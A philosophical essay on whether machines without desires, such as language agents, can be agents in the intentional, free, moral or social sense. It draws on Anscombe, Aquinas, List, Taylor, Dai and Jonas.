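# Can Machines Without Desires Be Social or Political Agents?

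## What the question asks: agents, tools, intellect and will

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to. A tool serves the purposes of whoever uses it, even if it runs automatically. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made agents and tools harder to tell apart. Companies now sell "AI agents" that search, plan, buy things and write software with little supervision, but many philosophers doubt that such systems act at all. Much of the doubt concerns desire. People act because they want things, and it is not obvious that a computer program wants anything.

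In everyday speech, we say that a thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold, a payroll program calculates the month's wages and issues the payments, a language agent books a trip, and a company signs a contract. A language agent is a large language model run in a loop with memory and software tools so that its text outputs cause actions. In a very thin sense, all four act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest English use of "agent" in the Oxford English Dictionary comes from a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where the word meant "a force capable of acting on matter". Acid is an agent in that sense. Philosophers who ask whether machines can act have a narrower sense in mind.

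### Acting for a reason

The standard account of action goes back to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 article by Donald Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the account holds that intentional action is more basic than action in general, and that acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Suppose a householder turns on a light and alerts a burglar she didn't know was there. Alerting the burglar is something she did, even though she didn't mean to, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

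According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), Anscombe held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it. A man asked why he is moving his arm up and down might say that he is pumping water, and if asked why he is doing that, he might say that it is to refill the house supply. Each answer redescribes the same movement and shows its purpose. The question does not apply if the man did not know he was doing the thing, or knew it only by noticing it. A thermostat cannot answer such a question, but a language agent will answer fluently, which makes it a harder case. When it is asked why it booked the early flight, its answer may give the reason it did so, or may only be text of the kind that usually follows such a question.

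Davidson's version is the more familiar one. On his early view, a reason pairs a desire with a belief. A traveller books the early flight because she wants to be in Lisbon by Friday and believes the flight will get her there. Davidson added that the desire and the belief must cause the action in the right way. In his example, a climber intends to rid himself of another man's weight by loosening his grip on the rope, and the intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens by itself. His intention caused the movement he intended, but he did not let go intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such cases the most serious and persistent problem for the causal theory. The pairing of belief and desire is also disputed, because many philosophers of action now hold, with Michael Bratman, that an intention is a separate state that plays a role in planning that no combination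 of beliefs and desires can play.

This account does not settle whether machines can be agents, because it specifies what an agent has (beliefs, desires, perhaps intentions) but not what it takes to have them. Realists require internal states with the right content. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict it well by taking what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the system as having beliefs and desires and as acting rationally on them. According to the encyclopedia, there is no obvious obstacle to artificial agency on Dennett's approach, but a great deal of uncertainty on the realist one.

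In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Wong distinguishes two questions about action. The first is which behaviours are actions: raising a hand in greeting is one, but a hand rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain is not. The second is whether the system can act at all. Wong argues that philosophers have mostly skipped the second question because they started from healthy adult humans, whose agency nobody seriously doubted. With AI, we have to ask whether the system can act before we ask which of its behaviours are actions.

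### The engineers' definition

AI researchers tend to start from a much lighter notion. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, count as an agent anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Later versions of the definition, such as the one in the lecture notes *Agents*, have "actuators" for "effectors". A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a program takes in and puts out strings of bits. Put mathematically, an agent's behaviour is a function

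f : P* → A

where P* is the set of possible histories of percepts and A the set of available actions. Whatever the system has perceived so far, the function fixes what it does next.

A thermostat counts as an agent under this definition, which does not require an agent to act for reasons. The thermometer is its sensor, the switch is its actuator, and a rule maps temperature readings to "on" or "off". Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the textbook, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots, so the example is not an invention of the definition's critics.

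The definition covers much more than that. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and if taking input counts as sensing and giving output as acting, then every program is an agent. Under their stricter test, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and so affects what it will sense later. The payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for the next call. The thermostat still passes, as does a bacterium, and Franklin and Graesser accepted both results. A language agent booking a trip would also pass, because each thing it does on a website changes the page it reads next. But Franklin and Graesser let an agent's "own" agenda include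 goals that a designer built in, and many philosophers dispute whether such goals are the system's own.

Russell and Norvig offered the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" (quoted in Franklin and Graesser), and did not claim that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. Wong complains that the 2020 edition of their textbook assumes without argument that artificial systems are agents. The complaint seems fair against anyone who treats a convenient notion as a discovery about what these systems are, but it has less force against engineers who only need a word for the thing they are building. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions from computer science and say that their own account does not require human-like mental states. They note that a robot may cross a room successfully without beliefs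 about the room that resemble a person's.

Two documents from 2026 show how widely uses of the word "agency" still differ. On 22 May IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium, held a symposium on whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by it. According to the conference report, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that they do not, because philosophers expect an agent to pursue its own ends, while the AI agents of computer science pursue ends that someone else has assigned. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that present language models are agents in any meaningful sense, since on her view they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. But the ethicist Dominic Martin required only that a system represent the world, have motivational states such as goals or preferences, and be able to act on both, which he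 considered a fairly low threshold. The disagreement is therefore not simply between the two disciplines, although the views of a dozen invited speakers cannot show how opinion divides more widely.

The other document, *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), is a University of Michigan working paper by the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton. They give up looking for a single definition of agency and score systems on seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. They think a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust has enough of them for "some title to being an agent".

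### Intellect, will and the shopping list

An older vocabulary divides the work of the mind between intellect and will. Intellection is the act of the intellect, which is understanding what something is or what is the case. Volition is the act of the will, which is settling on an end or a course of action and being moved towards it. Knowing that the train leaves at nine belongs to the intellect, and resolving to catch it belongs to the will. (Some modern theorists keep "volition" for an uncaused mental act from which all outward action springs. The broader sense carries no such commitment.)

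A desire is a state that inclines its holder to bring something about. Theories differ on whether the holder must feel it, so a more neutral term is useful. A motivational state is any internal state, felt or not, that specifies how things are to be and helps to steer behaviour.

Anscombe's shopping list is still the clearest illustration of the difference between a desire and a belief. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if the basket holds margarine and the detective has written "butter", he corrects his list. If the shopper's list has "butter", he goes back to the shelf and changes what is in the basket. Frost (2012) built a doctoral dissertation on Anscombe's underlying distinction between mistakes in judgment, such as the detective writing the wrong word, and mistakes in performance,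 such as the shopper taking the wrong item.

Philosophers now call this difference direction of fit. Anscombe used the two lists to contrast practical with theoretical thought, and later writers applied the point to belief and desire. A belief ought to match the world and is mistaken if it doesn't, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

We can't tell which kind of list it is from the words alone, so we have to see what happens when the list and the basket don't match. The same goes for a line such as "flight to Lisbon, Friday" in a language agent's memory, which could be a record of a booking or an instruction to make one. Even a thermostat has a state of each kind. Its temperature reading is supposed to match the room, and its set point is the temperature to which the heating brings the room. The set point is a motivational state by the broad definition just given,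 but calling it a desire is a much stronger claim, which most people would hesitate to make.

### How a language agent works

Developers first pre-train a large neural network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers or attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When someone uses the system, the developer supplies written instructions and the user adds a request, say for a trip to Lisbon. Ordinary software passes this text to the model, which outputs either a reply or a command in a fixed format, such as a flight search. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model signals that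 the task is finished or the software ends the process.

The loop greatly expands what the model can bring about. Chai and Railton observe that a language model by itself can act only in response to prompts. In their example, a user asks an agent with tools to buy a cinema ticket. The agent checks the schedules and reviews, takes into account what it has learned about the user's tastes, and pays, without separate instructions for each step. The system works out how to achieve a goal that the user has set. Chai and Railton add that, for now, people specify most of the end goals of such systems.

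### Five senses of "agent"

Much of the argument about whether machines are agents goes wrong because "agent" has several meanings. At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished levels of agency and advised against asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. Five senses of the word are worth distinguishing.

A minimal agent pursues some goal and adjusts to its surroundings as it does so, though even this definition is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) require a minimal agent to sustain itself through its own metabolism, which includes bacteria but excludes computers.

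On the standard account, an intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. Many philosophers would count a dog walking to its bowl as one. Davidson would have disagreed, because he thought that such attitudes require language. A free agent also has some control over what motivates it. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons, unlike other agents, form desires about their desires. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Sebo's "rational agency" is a similar idea, and includes revising one's beliefs and desires in light of reasons.

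A moral agent is one that can rightly be praised or blamed for what it does. A two-year-old can break a vase on purpose, but few people would blame her as they would an adult.

The social or political sense adds something of a different sort, namely dealings between agents. Others address a social or political agent, rely on it, hold it to account or settle conflicts with it. Reliance alone would not be enough, since we rely on thermostats but do not ask them to explain themselves. Accountability means being open to demands for reasons, to blame, and to penalties or duties of repair. Drawing on P. F. Strawson, Alexis Morin-Martel told the symposium that ordinary social life depends on treating others as answerable in this way, as able to explain and to apologise. According to Facal's summary, he worried that people who cannot tell whether they are talking to a machine may stop treating humans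 this way.

The example of companies suggests that social agency might not require a humanlike mind. Regulators fine companies and courts break them up, and Chai and Railton stress that this does not presuppose that a company has a unified psyche or moral emotions. If so, a machine that wants nothing might still have a place in social or political life. But companies may be able to answer for what they do only because the people inside them want things.

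### Four views and four disputes

Philosophers have given four main answers to the question of what makes something an agent. Some require both intellect and will. Others require original purposes, which belong to the thing itself, and regard an artefact's purposes as derived from its designer or user. A third group requires only states that function as beliefs and goals, whatever the system is made of and whether or not it feels anything. A fourth group holds that social practice and law make something an agent by giving it a standing that others recognise.

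These views differ on whether anything can act without desire, and on whether a goal that others give a machine can be the machine's own. They also differ on whether present AI systems have wants stable enough to count as theirs, and on whether a thing that wants nothing can be held responsible for what it does or take part in politics.

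## The view that an agent needs both intellect and will

The oldest of the four views comes from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who built on Aristotle's work and whose followers are called Thomists. On this view, an agent in the full sense has an intellect, through which it understands its goal, and a will, which inclines it towards that goal.

### Why thought alone moves nothing

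In *De Anima* (*On the Soul*; J. A. Smith's translation, reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology), Aristotle asks what makes an animal move from one place to another. He rules out the power of nutrition because plants have it and stay where they are, and perception because some animals perceive but never move about. Thought alone is not enough, since a person can think of something terrifying without feeling any urge to run, and someone who knows medicine is not necessarily healing anyone. Appetite alone doesn't fully explain movement either, because people with self-control have appetites that they refuse to follow.

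His answer gives thought and appetite unequal roles. Appetite supplies the end, and thought works out how to reach it. Suppose a doctor wants her patient to recover. She reasons that he needs to be warm, that a blanket would warm him, and that there is a blanket in the cupboard. Her reasoning ends at the cupboard and her action begins there. Aristotle concludes that the mind never produces movement without appetite, since even a carefully calculated action needs a wish behind it, and a wish is a kind of appetite. But appetite can move people against their own calculations, as it does when they give in to temptation. (Hume later argued that reason alone never moves us, and Kant that it can.)

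The simplest self-movement takes very little thought. In *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, Aristotle describes a creature that wants to drink, perceives that something is drink, and drinks at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium*, he meant his account to cover every animal that moves itself, from humans to insects. An insect therefore moves itself without intellect. But choice involves intellect, since the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.2) defines choice as either "intellect influenced by appetite or appetite influenced by intellect", as Aquinas quotes it in New Advent's *Question 13. Choice, which is an act of the will*.

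Aristotle's argument rules out a machine that acts on knowledge alone, but not one that also has an appetite. A language agent that could list every step of booking a trip, but had no inclination to take any of them, would be like the doctor who knows the cure and does not treat the patient.

### The will as an appetite that understands

Aquinas defined the will as intellectual appetite, using "appetite" for any inclination towards some good. In *Question 59. The will of the angels* (New Advent), part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he sorts appetites by the knowledge that goes with them. Plants and lifeless bodies have natural appetites, which involve no knowledge. Animals have sensitive appetites, which arise when they perceive a particular good, such as something sweet. A being with an intellect also understands goodness in general, so it can want something because it judges it to be good,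 and this kind of appetite is the will.

He illustrates the difference with an arrow and a sheep. The arrow flies to the target because an archer sent it there, and it makes no judgement. The sheep runs from the wolf because it judges the wolf to be harmful, but it makes that judgement by natural instinct, not freely. A person can ask whether running away would be good and compare it with other good things she might do.

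Aquinas traces freedom to this ability to compare. In New Advent's *Question 82. The will*, he argues that the will can want only what appears good in some way, but that no particular good compels it, because there are many kinds of good. In Question 13, he explains that reason can look at anything short of complete happiness and see both what is good about it and what it lacks. The traveller choosing a flight can think about arriving in Lisbon on time or about the sleep she will lose, and her will can follow either thought.

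Aquinas thought that coercion takes away this freedom of the will, but that some other kinds of necessity do not. For example, someone who wants to cross the sea has to want a ship, and everyone wants happiness by nature. He also held that we choose only the means to our ultimate end, never the end itself. A Thomist therefore cannot fault a machine merely for not having chosen its final goal, since people have not chosen theirs.

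Intellect and will also move each other. The intellect moves the will by presenting something as good, and so as a goal to pursue. The will moves the intellect more directly, by setting it to work, as when someone decides to learn an art. Aquinas compares the will to a king who looks after the whole kingdom and directs governors who each look after one city. He holds that every act of will needs an earlier act of understanding, but some acts of understanding need no earlier act of will. This avoids a circle in which neither could begin. The series starts in the intellect, and he holds that God, a higher intellect than ours, starts it.

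### Angels, who want things without feeling anything

Aquinas believed that some agents have no passions. Angels, as he conceived them, have no bodies, so they lack the sensory appetite to which fear, anger and craving belong. They still have wills, because they understand goodness in general. Aquinas therefore could not have argued, as people often do, that machines cannot act because they feel nothing.

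Aquinas considered the objection that appetite is a desire for something one lacks, and so an imperfection that the blessed angels could not have. He answered that appetite extends to goods one already has. An angel loves by wishing someone well, and is glad when its will rests in a good it possesses. Question 82 describes such acts as "simple affections without passion or commotion of the soul". He also held that angels see at once what is good and choose it without deliberating.

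The example of angels shows that the will, as Aquinas conceives it, requires an appetite for the good but not felt craving, even for readers who don't believe in angels. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, works in the same tradition and allows that one could speak of appetites in this broad sense even in inanimate things, including AI. He adds that emotions are part of human moral virtue. A machine without emotions might therefore lack courage or temperance even if it could act.

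Aquinas held that wherever there is intellect, there is free will. He writes in *De Veritate* that "the entire notion of freedom depends upon the manner of knowledge" (translation at aquinas.cc). A Thomist therefore cannot say that a machine fully understands but has no will, because a machine that grasped goodness as such would also have a will. On this view, whether a machine could have a will depends on whether it could have an intellect.

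### Onyeukaziri's argument about AI

Onyeukaziri (2023), in *Action and Agency in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this tradition to AI in an argument of thirteen short steps. He begins by conceding a good deal. Experience shows that AI systems perform some intelligent actions, so they are capable of action. Whatever is capable of action has agency, by the definition of agency, and so AI systems have agency. (He does not extend this to ordinary computers, in which he thinks that things merely happen.)

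He then argues that this agency is limited. Even in people, not all actions are free. Free action requires rationality and, above all, free will, which AI lacks, so AI is not a free agent. Since free agency implies autonomy, he concludes that AI has no autonomy, and since moral responsibility requires autonomy, AI cannot be morally responsible for anything. Onyeukaziri thinks that individual nations or the global community must decide by policy who is responsible for what these systems do, but he does not suggest who it should be.

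The step about autonomy does not follow as he states it. Even if free agency implies autonomy, something could be autonomous without being a free agent, just as something can be an animal without being a dog. He needs the converse, that autonomy implies free agency. He could easily add it, because elsewhere he treats "autonomous" and "free" as equivalent. But he also rejects the view, which he attributes to Margaret Boden, that autonomy comes in degrees. Anyone who holds that view can accept that AI lacks free will and still think it has some autonomy.

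A more serious problem is that Onyeukaziri's claims about agents contradict each other if read literally. Early in the paper, he writes that an agent must have both intellect and will, and that these powers "define an agent". A few pages later he calls AI an agent, although on his account it has no will and does not have intellect in the human sense.

He could avoid this problem with his own distinction between *agere*, which covers acts and operations in general, and *operari*, which covers human acts with moral significance. Intellect and will could define agents in the second sense, while AI is an agent only in the first. This reading fits Aquinas, who thought that sheep act, but not freely. It also makes the view more modest, because it now claims only that AI systems are not free and responsible agents. Many people who reject Aquinas's account of the soul would agree with that about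 present systems.

### A premise that comes with a condition

Most of the argument depends on the premise that AI has no free will, which Onyeukaziri asserts only conditionally. He writes that the premise holds for those who do not accept a "materialistic-deterministic-non-causal view of the person and action". By this he means roughly the view that people are wholly physical, that earlier events and natural laws determine what they do, and that brain activity explains their actions without beliefs and desires playing any part.

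He gives those who do accept such a view no reason to deny that AI has free will. Suppose people are physical systems whose choices follow from earlier events. If that means people have no free will, they are no different from AI. If people have free will anyway, then a deterministic physical system can have it, and AI might too.

The condition also combines views that people can hold separately. Davidson, for example, held both a causal theory of action and the view that mental events are physical events. Onyeukaziri mentions that John Searle accepts a causal theory of action without being a dualist (someone who holds that mind and body are distinct). A reader might accept one of the combined views and reject the others, and it is unclear how the premise applies to such a reader.

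Onyeukaziri also argues that AI is not free because free will depends on grasping goodness, truth and justice, and no computer scientist can write an algorithm for these. He notes that philosophers still disagree about what they are. But if people can recognise a good deed without being able to define goodness, the lack of a definition does not show that a machine could not recognise one. Developers of language models also do not write out rules for most of what the models do. Onyeukaziri would answer that the human intellect grasps goodness directly, and that no computation amounts to this. He supports that with the scholastic doctrine that the intellect is immaterial, which a materialist denies.

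Michael Augros, who teaches at Thomas Aquinas College, defends the same conclusion from Catholic doctrine in the National Catholic Register's *AI Has No Soul — and Never Will*. The Catechism teaches that intellect and will belong to a spiritual soul and that God creates every such soul directly. Developers cannot make one, so Augros concludes that no AI system will ever think or choose. The argument gives people outside the tradition no reason to accept its conclusion. It also has a gap for believers, because God could presumably give a soul to a machine, as Alan Turing replied to a similar argument in 1950. Augros might fill the gap with his comparison to a bronze statue. Casting bronze as a statue does not turn the metal into a new kind of thing, and in his view arranging components into an AI system does not turn them into one living being that could have a soul.

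### List's three conditions for free will

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that machines could have free will in the ordinary sense of the term. He begins with the courts, where a judge who asks whether a defendant acted freely wants to know, for example, whether he planned the crime or did the harm while sleepwalking, not whether he could break the laws of nature.

List draws three conditions from such cases and treats them as jointly necessary and sufficient for free will. The entity must be an intentional agent, which acts on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning that it could do more than one thing. And it must have causal control, so that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

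List defines a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. The definition does not mention feeling. If we need beliefs and desires to explain a system's behaviour, List takes that as evidence that the system has them, but he denies that having them consists in our needing them for the explanation. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but the ability does not consist in having the licence.

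Alternative possibilities seem harder to attribute to a computer, because the complete state of a deterministic program fixes what it does next. List replies that a system can be deterministic when we describe it in full detail and indeterministic when we describe it in terms of what it believes and wants. Let M stand for the beliefs and goals of a language agent booking a flight. Many detailed states of the hardware could amount to M. Suppose the agent books the early flight from one of these states, m₁, and the late flight from another, m₂. Then only the early flight is possible given m₁, but either flight is possible given M alone. List holds that we should look for alternatives at the level of M because that is the level at which we explain choices. He makes the same argument about people and their neurons.

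Onyeukaziri also thinks that a responsible agent must have been able to do otherwise, but List's account would not satisfy him. List's alternatives appear only when we leave out the details that settle what happens, and many people want the future to be open even when every detail is included. This objection is fair, but List's account bases human freedom on the same kind of alternatives. The objection therefore gives no reason to treat machines differently from people unless human choices are open in some stronger way. In a survey that List cites, nearly 60% of professional philosophers were compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if determinism is true.

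List tests for causal control by asking what would have happened if the agent's state of mind had been different. A committee member's intention to vote yes explains why she raises her arm, because she would not have raised it without that intention and would have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances. Her exact pattern of brain activity is too specific to explain the vote in this way. An AI system would have control in the same sense if changing how it represented the traveller's deadline reliably changed which flight it booked.

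List doesn't think that selecting among options is enough for free will. A chess computer ranks the legal moves and plays the best one, but he thinks we can explain its play equally well by a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. He attributes free will to neither the chess computer nor a thermostat, which is simpler still. The chess computer is a harder case than he makes it sound, because he admits in a footnote that if we have to mention its objective function to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the goal after all.

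List does not claim that any present system has free will, although he cites Martela, who claims that agents built on language models do. He argues that free will does not require consciousness. He also doesn't think it matters much that many systems wait for a prompt, since a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes up. He thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. Great apes plausibly meet his three conditions for free will, but few people would hold an ape morally responsible. The three conditions may also apply to companies and other organised groups, whose agency he has defended with Philip Pettit.

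### Choosing an option and seeing it as good

Aquinas dealt with a similar argument about animals, and his discussion could be used to reply to List. In Question 13 he considers a sheep that eats one kind of grass and refuses another, which looks like choosing. He also considers a hound that chases a stag to a crossroads, sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination.

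Aquinas denied that the sheep or the hound makes a choice. The sheep's appetite goes to a particular grass by nature, just as fire goes upwards. The hound's behaviour has a rational order, but the reasoning behind it is not the hound's. Aquinas compared this to an arrow, which flies as straight as if it were steering itself because the archer aimed it, and to clocks and all other machines, whose ordered movement comes from the people who build them. He thought God had ordered the instincts of animals in a similar way.

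A Thomist can therefore agree with List that explaining what a machine does requires describing it as choosing, and still deny that it chooses. The need for that description would show that reasoning lies behind the behaviour, but the reasoning might be the designer's. The Thomist can add that picking the highest item in a ranking differs from judging that item to be good. For example, a language agent can sort flights by price without any view on whether saving money is worth losing a night's sleep.

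This reply works well for clocks but is less convincing for trained systems, because the engineers who score a model's answers do not work out in advance the steps by which the model reaches them, and often cannot identify those steps afterwards. Aquinas also held that all members of an animal species act in the same way, and he took this as a sign that animals do not reason. Language models do not behave so uniformly. Some of their variety comes from random sampling, which is not choice. But a language agent can also produce an argument about whether a cheaper flight is worth the lost sleep, and then change the booking as a result.

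A Thomist such as Tabaczek will answer that the agent produces words about goodness without grasping what goodness is. Tabaczek doubts that AI could understand the first principles of action, such as that we should pursue good and avoid evil. He argues partly that such understanding is hard to imagine in a machine. But the systems he mentions are assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which did much less than current language agents, so his difficulty imagining it is weak evidence about these later systems. His other argument, that intellect and will belong to an immaterial soul and so cannot develop from matter, would apply to any machine.

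List and the Thomists may disagree less than they seem to. List calls a system responsible only if it is capable of moral thought, which would surely include judging whether an end is worth pursuing. He would credit a machine with this ability if we could not explain its behaviour well without assuming it. But a Thomist who thinks that the intellect is immaterial could not accept any behaviour as proof of the ability. That Thomist's case against machine agency does not depend on anything that machines fail to do, so improvements in AI could not refute it.

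## The view that an agent needs purposes of its own

Thomists say that the reasoning behind a machine's orderly behaviour may belong to its designer. Philosophers who don't appeal to an immaterial soul often say something similar about the machine's purposes. On their view, an agent acts for the sake of things that matter to it, but a machine serves ends that matter only to the people who build or use it. A very clever machine could still fail this test, because pursuing an end well doesn't make the end its own.

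### The payroll computer

The philosopher Charles Taylor developed this view in his *Philosophical Papers* (1985). In one of the essays, *The concept of a person*, he writes that a person must have her own point of view, from which her choices and plans originate, and be able to reply when others address her. Agency is a broader notion that also includes animals. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes Taylor as writing that "what is crucial about agents is that things matter to them".

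Taylor's contrasting example is a computer that calculates a payroll. We describe the machine this way because its designers built it, and its users run it, for that job. If someone ran the same program tomorrow to work out the digits of pi, the machine would be calculating pi. More realistically, a program that adds up a column of figures totals wages for one user and rainfall for another, and nothing in the machine determines which. The machine's purpose is derived, because it depends on the user. But a thirsty dog is looking for water no matter what anyone uses the dog for. Taylor calls this kind of purpose original.

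Something can serve another's purposes and also have its own. A sheepdog rounds up sheep for the farmer but drinks for itself. So showing that a machine has a user doesn't show that it is only a tool. A sceptic also has to show that it has no purposes besides the user's. One common reason for thinking it has none, stated in *Machine Intentions*, is that an artefact's design specification completely determines its purpose and function. This is roughly true of payroll software but less true of language models, since much of their behaviour is unplanned. However, behaviour can be unplanned without being purposeful, as when a car pulls to the left.

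Language agents also cast doubt on Taylor's claim that only the user's purpose identifies what a machine is doing. The payroll program runs identically whatever its figures stand for. A language agent booking a trip has "Lisbon, Friday" in its working text, and when the flight sells out it looks for another. An observer could tell what outcome the system was working towards without knowing who was using it. But this does not show that the outcome matters to the system. If the trip falls through, the traveller may miss her sister's wedding, while the agent seems to lose nothing. Dai calls purpose "orthogonal to capability", so on her view it makes no difference how much more AI can do than the computers Taylor had in mind.

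### Caring about one's own motives

An agent can have desires without caring which of them it acts on. Taylor's *What is human agency?*, also from the 1985 collection, starts from Frankfurt's 1971 article on free will, which separates two kinds of desire about one's own desires. The first is wanting only to have a desire, as when a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand her patients, without wanting to take any. The second is wanting a particular desire to move one to act, as when an addict wants his wish to stay clean to win out over his craving. Frankfurt called this second kind a second-order volition. He called a creature that has none a wanton, who "does not care about his will" (quoted in Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*).

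Lecture notes from MIT compare two addicts. One wants not to want the drug, but his craving is too strong for him. The other is a wanton, who takes the drug because he craves it and doesn't care that he is an addict. He may have conflicting desires and be skilled at working out how to get the drug, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt held that animals and young children are all wantons. The notes suggest that this is partly a stipulation, since most of us would still call an adult without second-order volitions a person.

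A wanton is still an agent, so Frankfurt's argument gives no reason to deny that a machine can act. A language agent that pursued whatever goal the latest prompt gave it, with no preference among goals, would resemble a wanton in its indifference. But a wanton acts on its own desires, and the dispute is over whether a language agent has any.

Taylor added a distinction between weak and strong evaluation. An addict who wants to lose his craving because the drug is expensive is making a weak evaluation, since he considers only which outcome would be better. Another addict, who wants to lose it because he is ashamed of how it makes him treat his children, is making a strong evaluation. He judges the craving unworthy and has a view about the kind of father he wants to be. In another passage that Dai quotes, Taylor describes someone who avoids a cowardly act "because I want to be a courageous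 and honourable human being".

Taylor regarded strong evaluation as the mark of human agency. Some philosophers doubt that all humans need it. *Human agents as strong evaluators* defends him against possible counterexamples from Owen Flanagan and Paul Johnston, and argues that people with no framework of strong evaluations would be in crisis. On Taylor's account, animals have original purposes but do not strongly evaluate their motives. A machine that lacked only strong evaluation would therefore be at least as much of an agent as a dog.

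### Dai's two kinds of agency

Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combines original purpose and strong evaluation in what she calls volitional agency. A volitional agent acts on desires of its own, and in choosing what to do it also chooses what to become. She contrasts this with mechanistic agency, the capacity to take in information and act on it in pursuit of a goal. She thinks AI systems may well be mechanistic agents. A language model's weights (its learned parameters) and internal activity represent the world, and its prompt and later training supply its goals. It acts by producing text. A robot arm told to move a bowl to the sink also qualifies.

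She illustrates the difference with driving. On the mechanistic view, someone who knew all the rules of the road and the best response to every situation would be a good driver. On the volitional view, the driver must also keep choosing to drive well.

Dai denies that AI has volitional agency partly because an AI's decisions do not change it. Running a language model once leaves its weights unchanged, whereas people become braver or more cowardly partly through what they do. But a single run produces only a word or part of one, and it would be surprising if a fraction of a second's thought changed a person's character. Language agents also keep notes that affect what they do later, and reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in response to its own outputs. Even a person with severe amnesia still acts, though she may learn little from her choices.

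Dai also says that a model's weights encode only representations of the world and no self-regard. She offers no evidence for this and later concedes that nobody can establish empirically whether strong evaluation is absent from an AI system. She objects that the research she criticises asks models about imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to drop a cinder block on a teenager's head to prevent an explosion, and that answering in writing is not the same as acting. The objection is fair for those tests, but it does not apply to a language agent that makes a payment by producing text.

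Her best argument comes in reply to an objection. In Constitutional AI, a training method that the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges and revises its outputs by a written list of principles. Dai allows that this may approximate strong evaluation, because it is a little like asking which version of the model would be morally better. She replies that people wrote the principles, so the model's purpose in following them is still derived. Her case therefore rests mainly on where the purposes of AI systems come from, and critics answer that evolution and upbringing give people their purposes too. (Dai herself concludes that we should treat AI as the outcome of political processes and not as an ethical agent.)

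### Staying alive as the source of purpose

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas used metabolism to explain how something comes to have purposes of its own, most fully in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything, an organism persists only by exchanging matter with its surroundings, and it dies if the exchange stops for good. Food and poison therefore matter to the organism itself, whatever an observer thinks of them. Jonas accused the early theorists of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A homing torpedo uses feedback to correct its course, but whether it hits its target matters only to the people fighting.

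*Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, bases a metabolic definition of minimal agency on a similar idea. An agent must be an individual whose own activity marks it off from its surroundings, so that an observer does not have to decide where it begins and ends. It must actively influence its exchanges with those surroundings and regulate them by a norm that comes from its need to maintain itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A bacterium that swims towards sugar fits the definition well because it builds its own membrane, drives its own movement, and will eventually die without food. A thermostat does not fit, because it is unharmed if the room freezes, and the householder decides which temperature is right.

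In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) distinguish autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. Their own definition of agency, intended for AI research, concerns only means. It requires a system to act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They credit language models with a modest degree of all three. Barandiaran and colleagues require autonomy in ends, which a system could lack however skilfully it pursued an objective someone gave it.

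A thing does not have goals just because it keeps itself going. A candle flame keeps itself alight by melting wax and drawing in air, but few people think it is trying to stay lit. Defenders of the biological view answer that the flame does not regulate this process. A bacterium changes direction when sugar becomes scarce, but a flame cannot move to another candle when its wax runs out.

A robotic vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low is a harder case for this view, because it regulates something it needs. It is not alive, since it does not make its own parts and a flat battery does not destroy it. But it is less clear that only things that build themselves can have anything at stake. Even if that is true, engineers might one day make a machine that builds and repairs itself.

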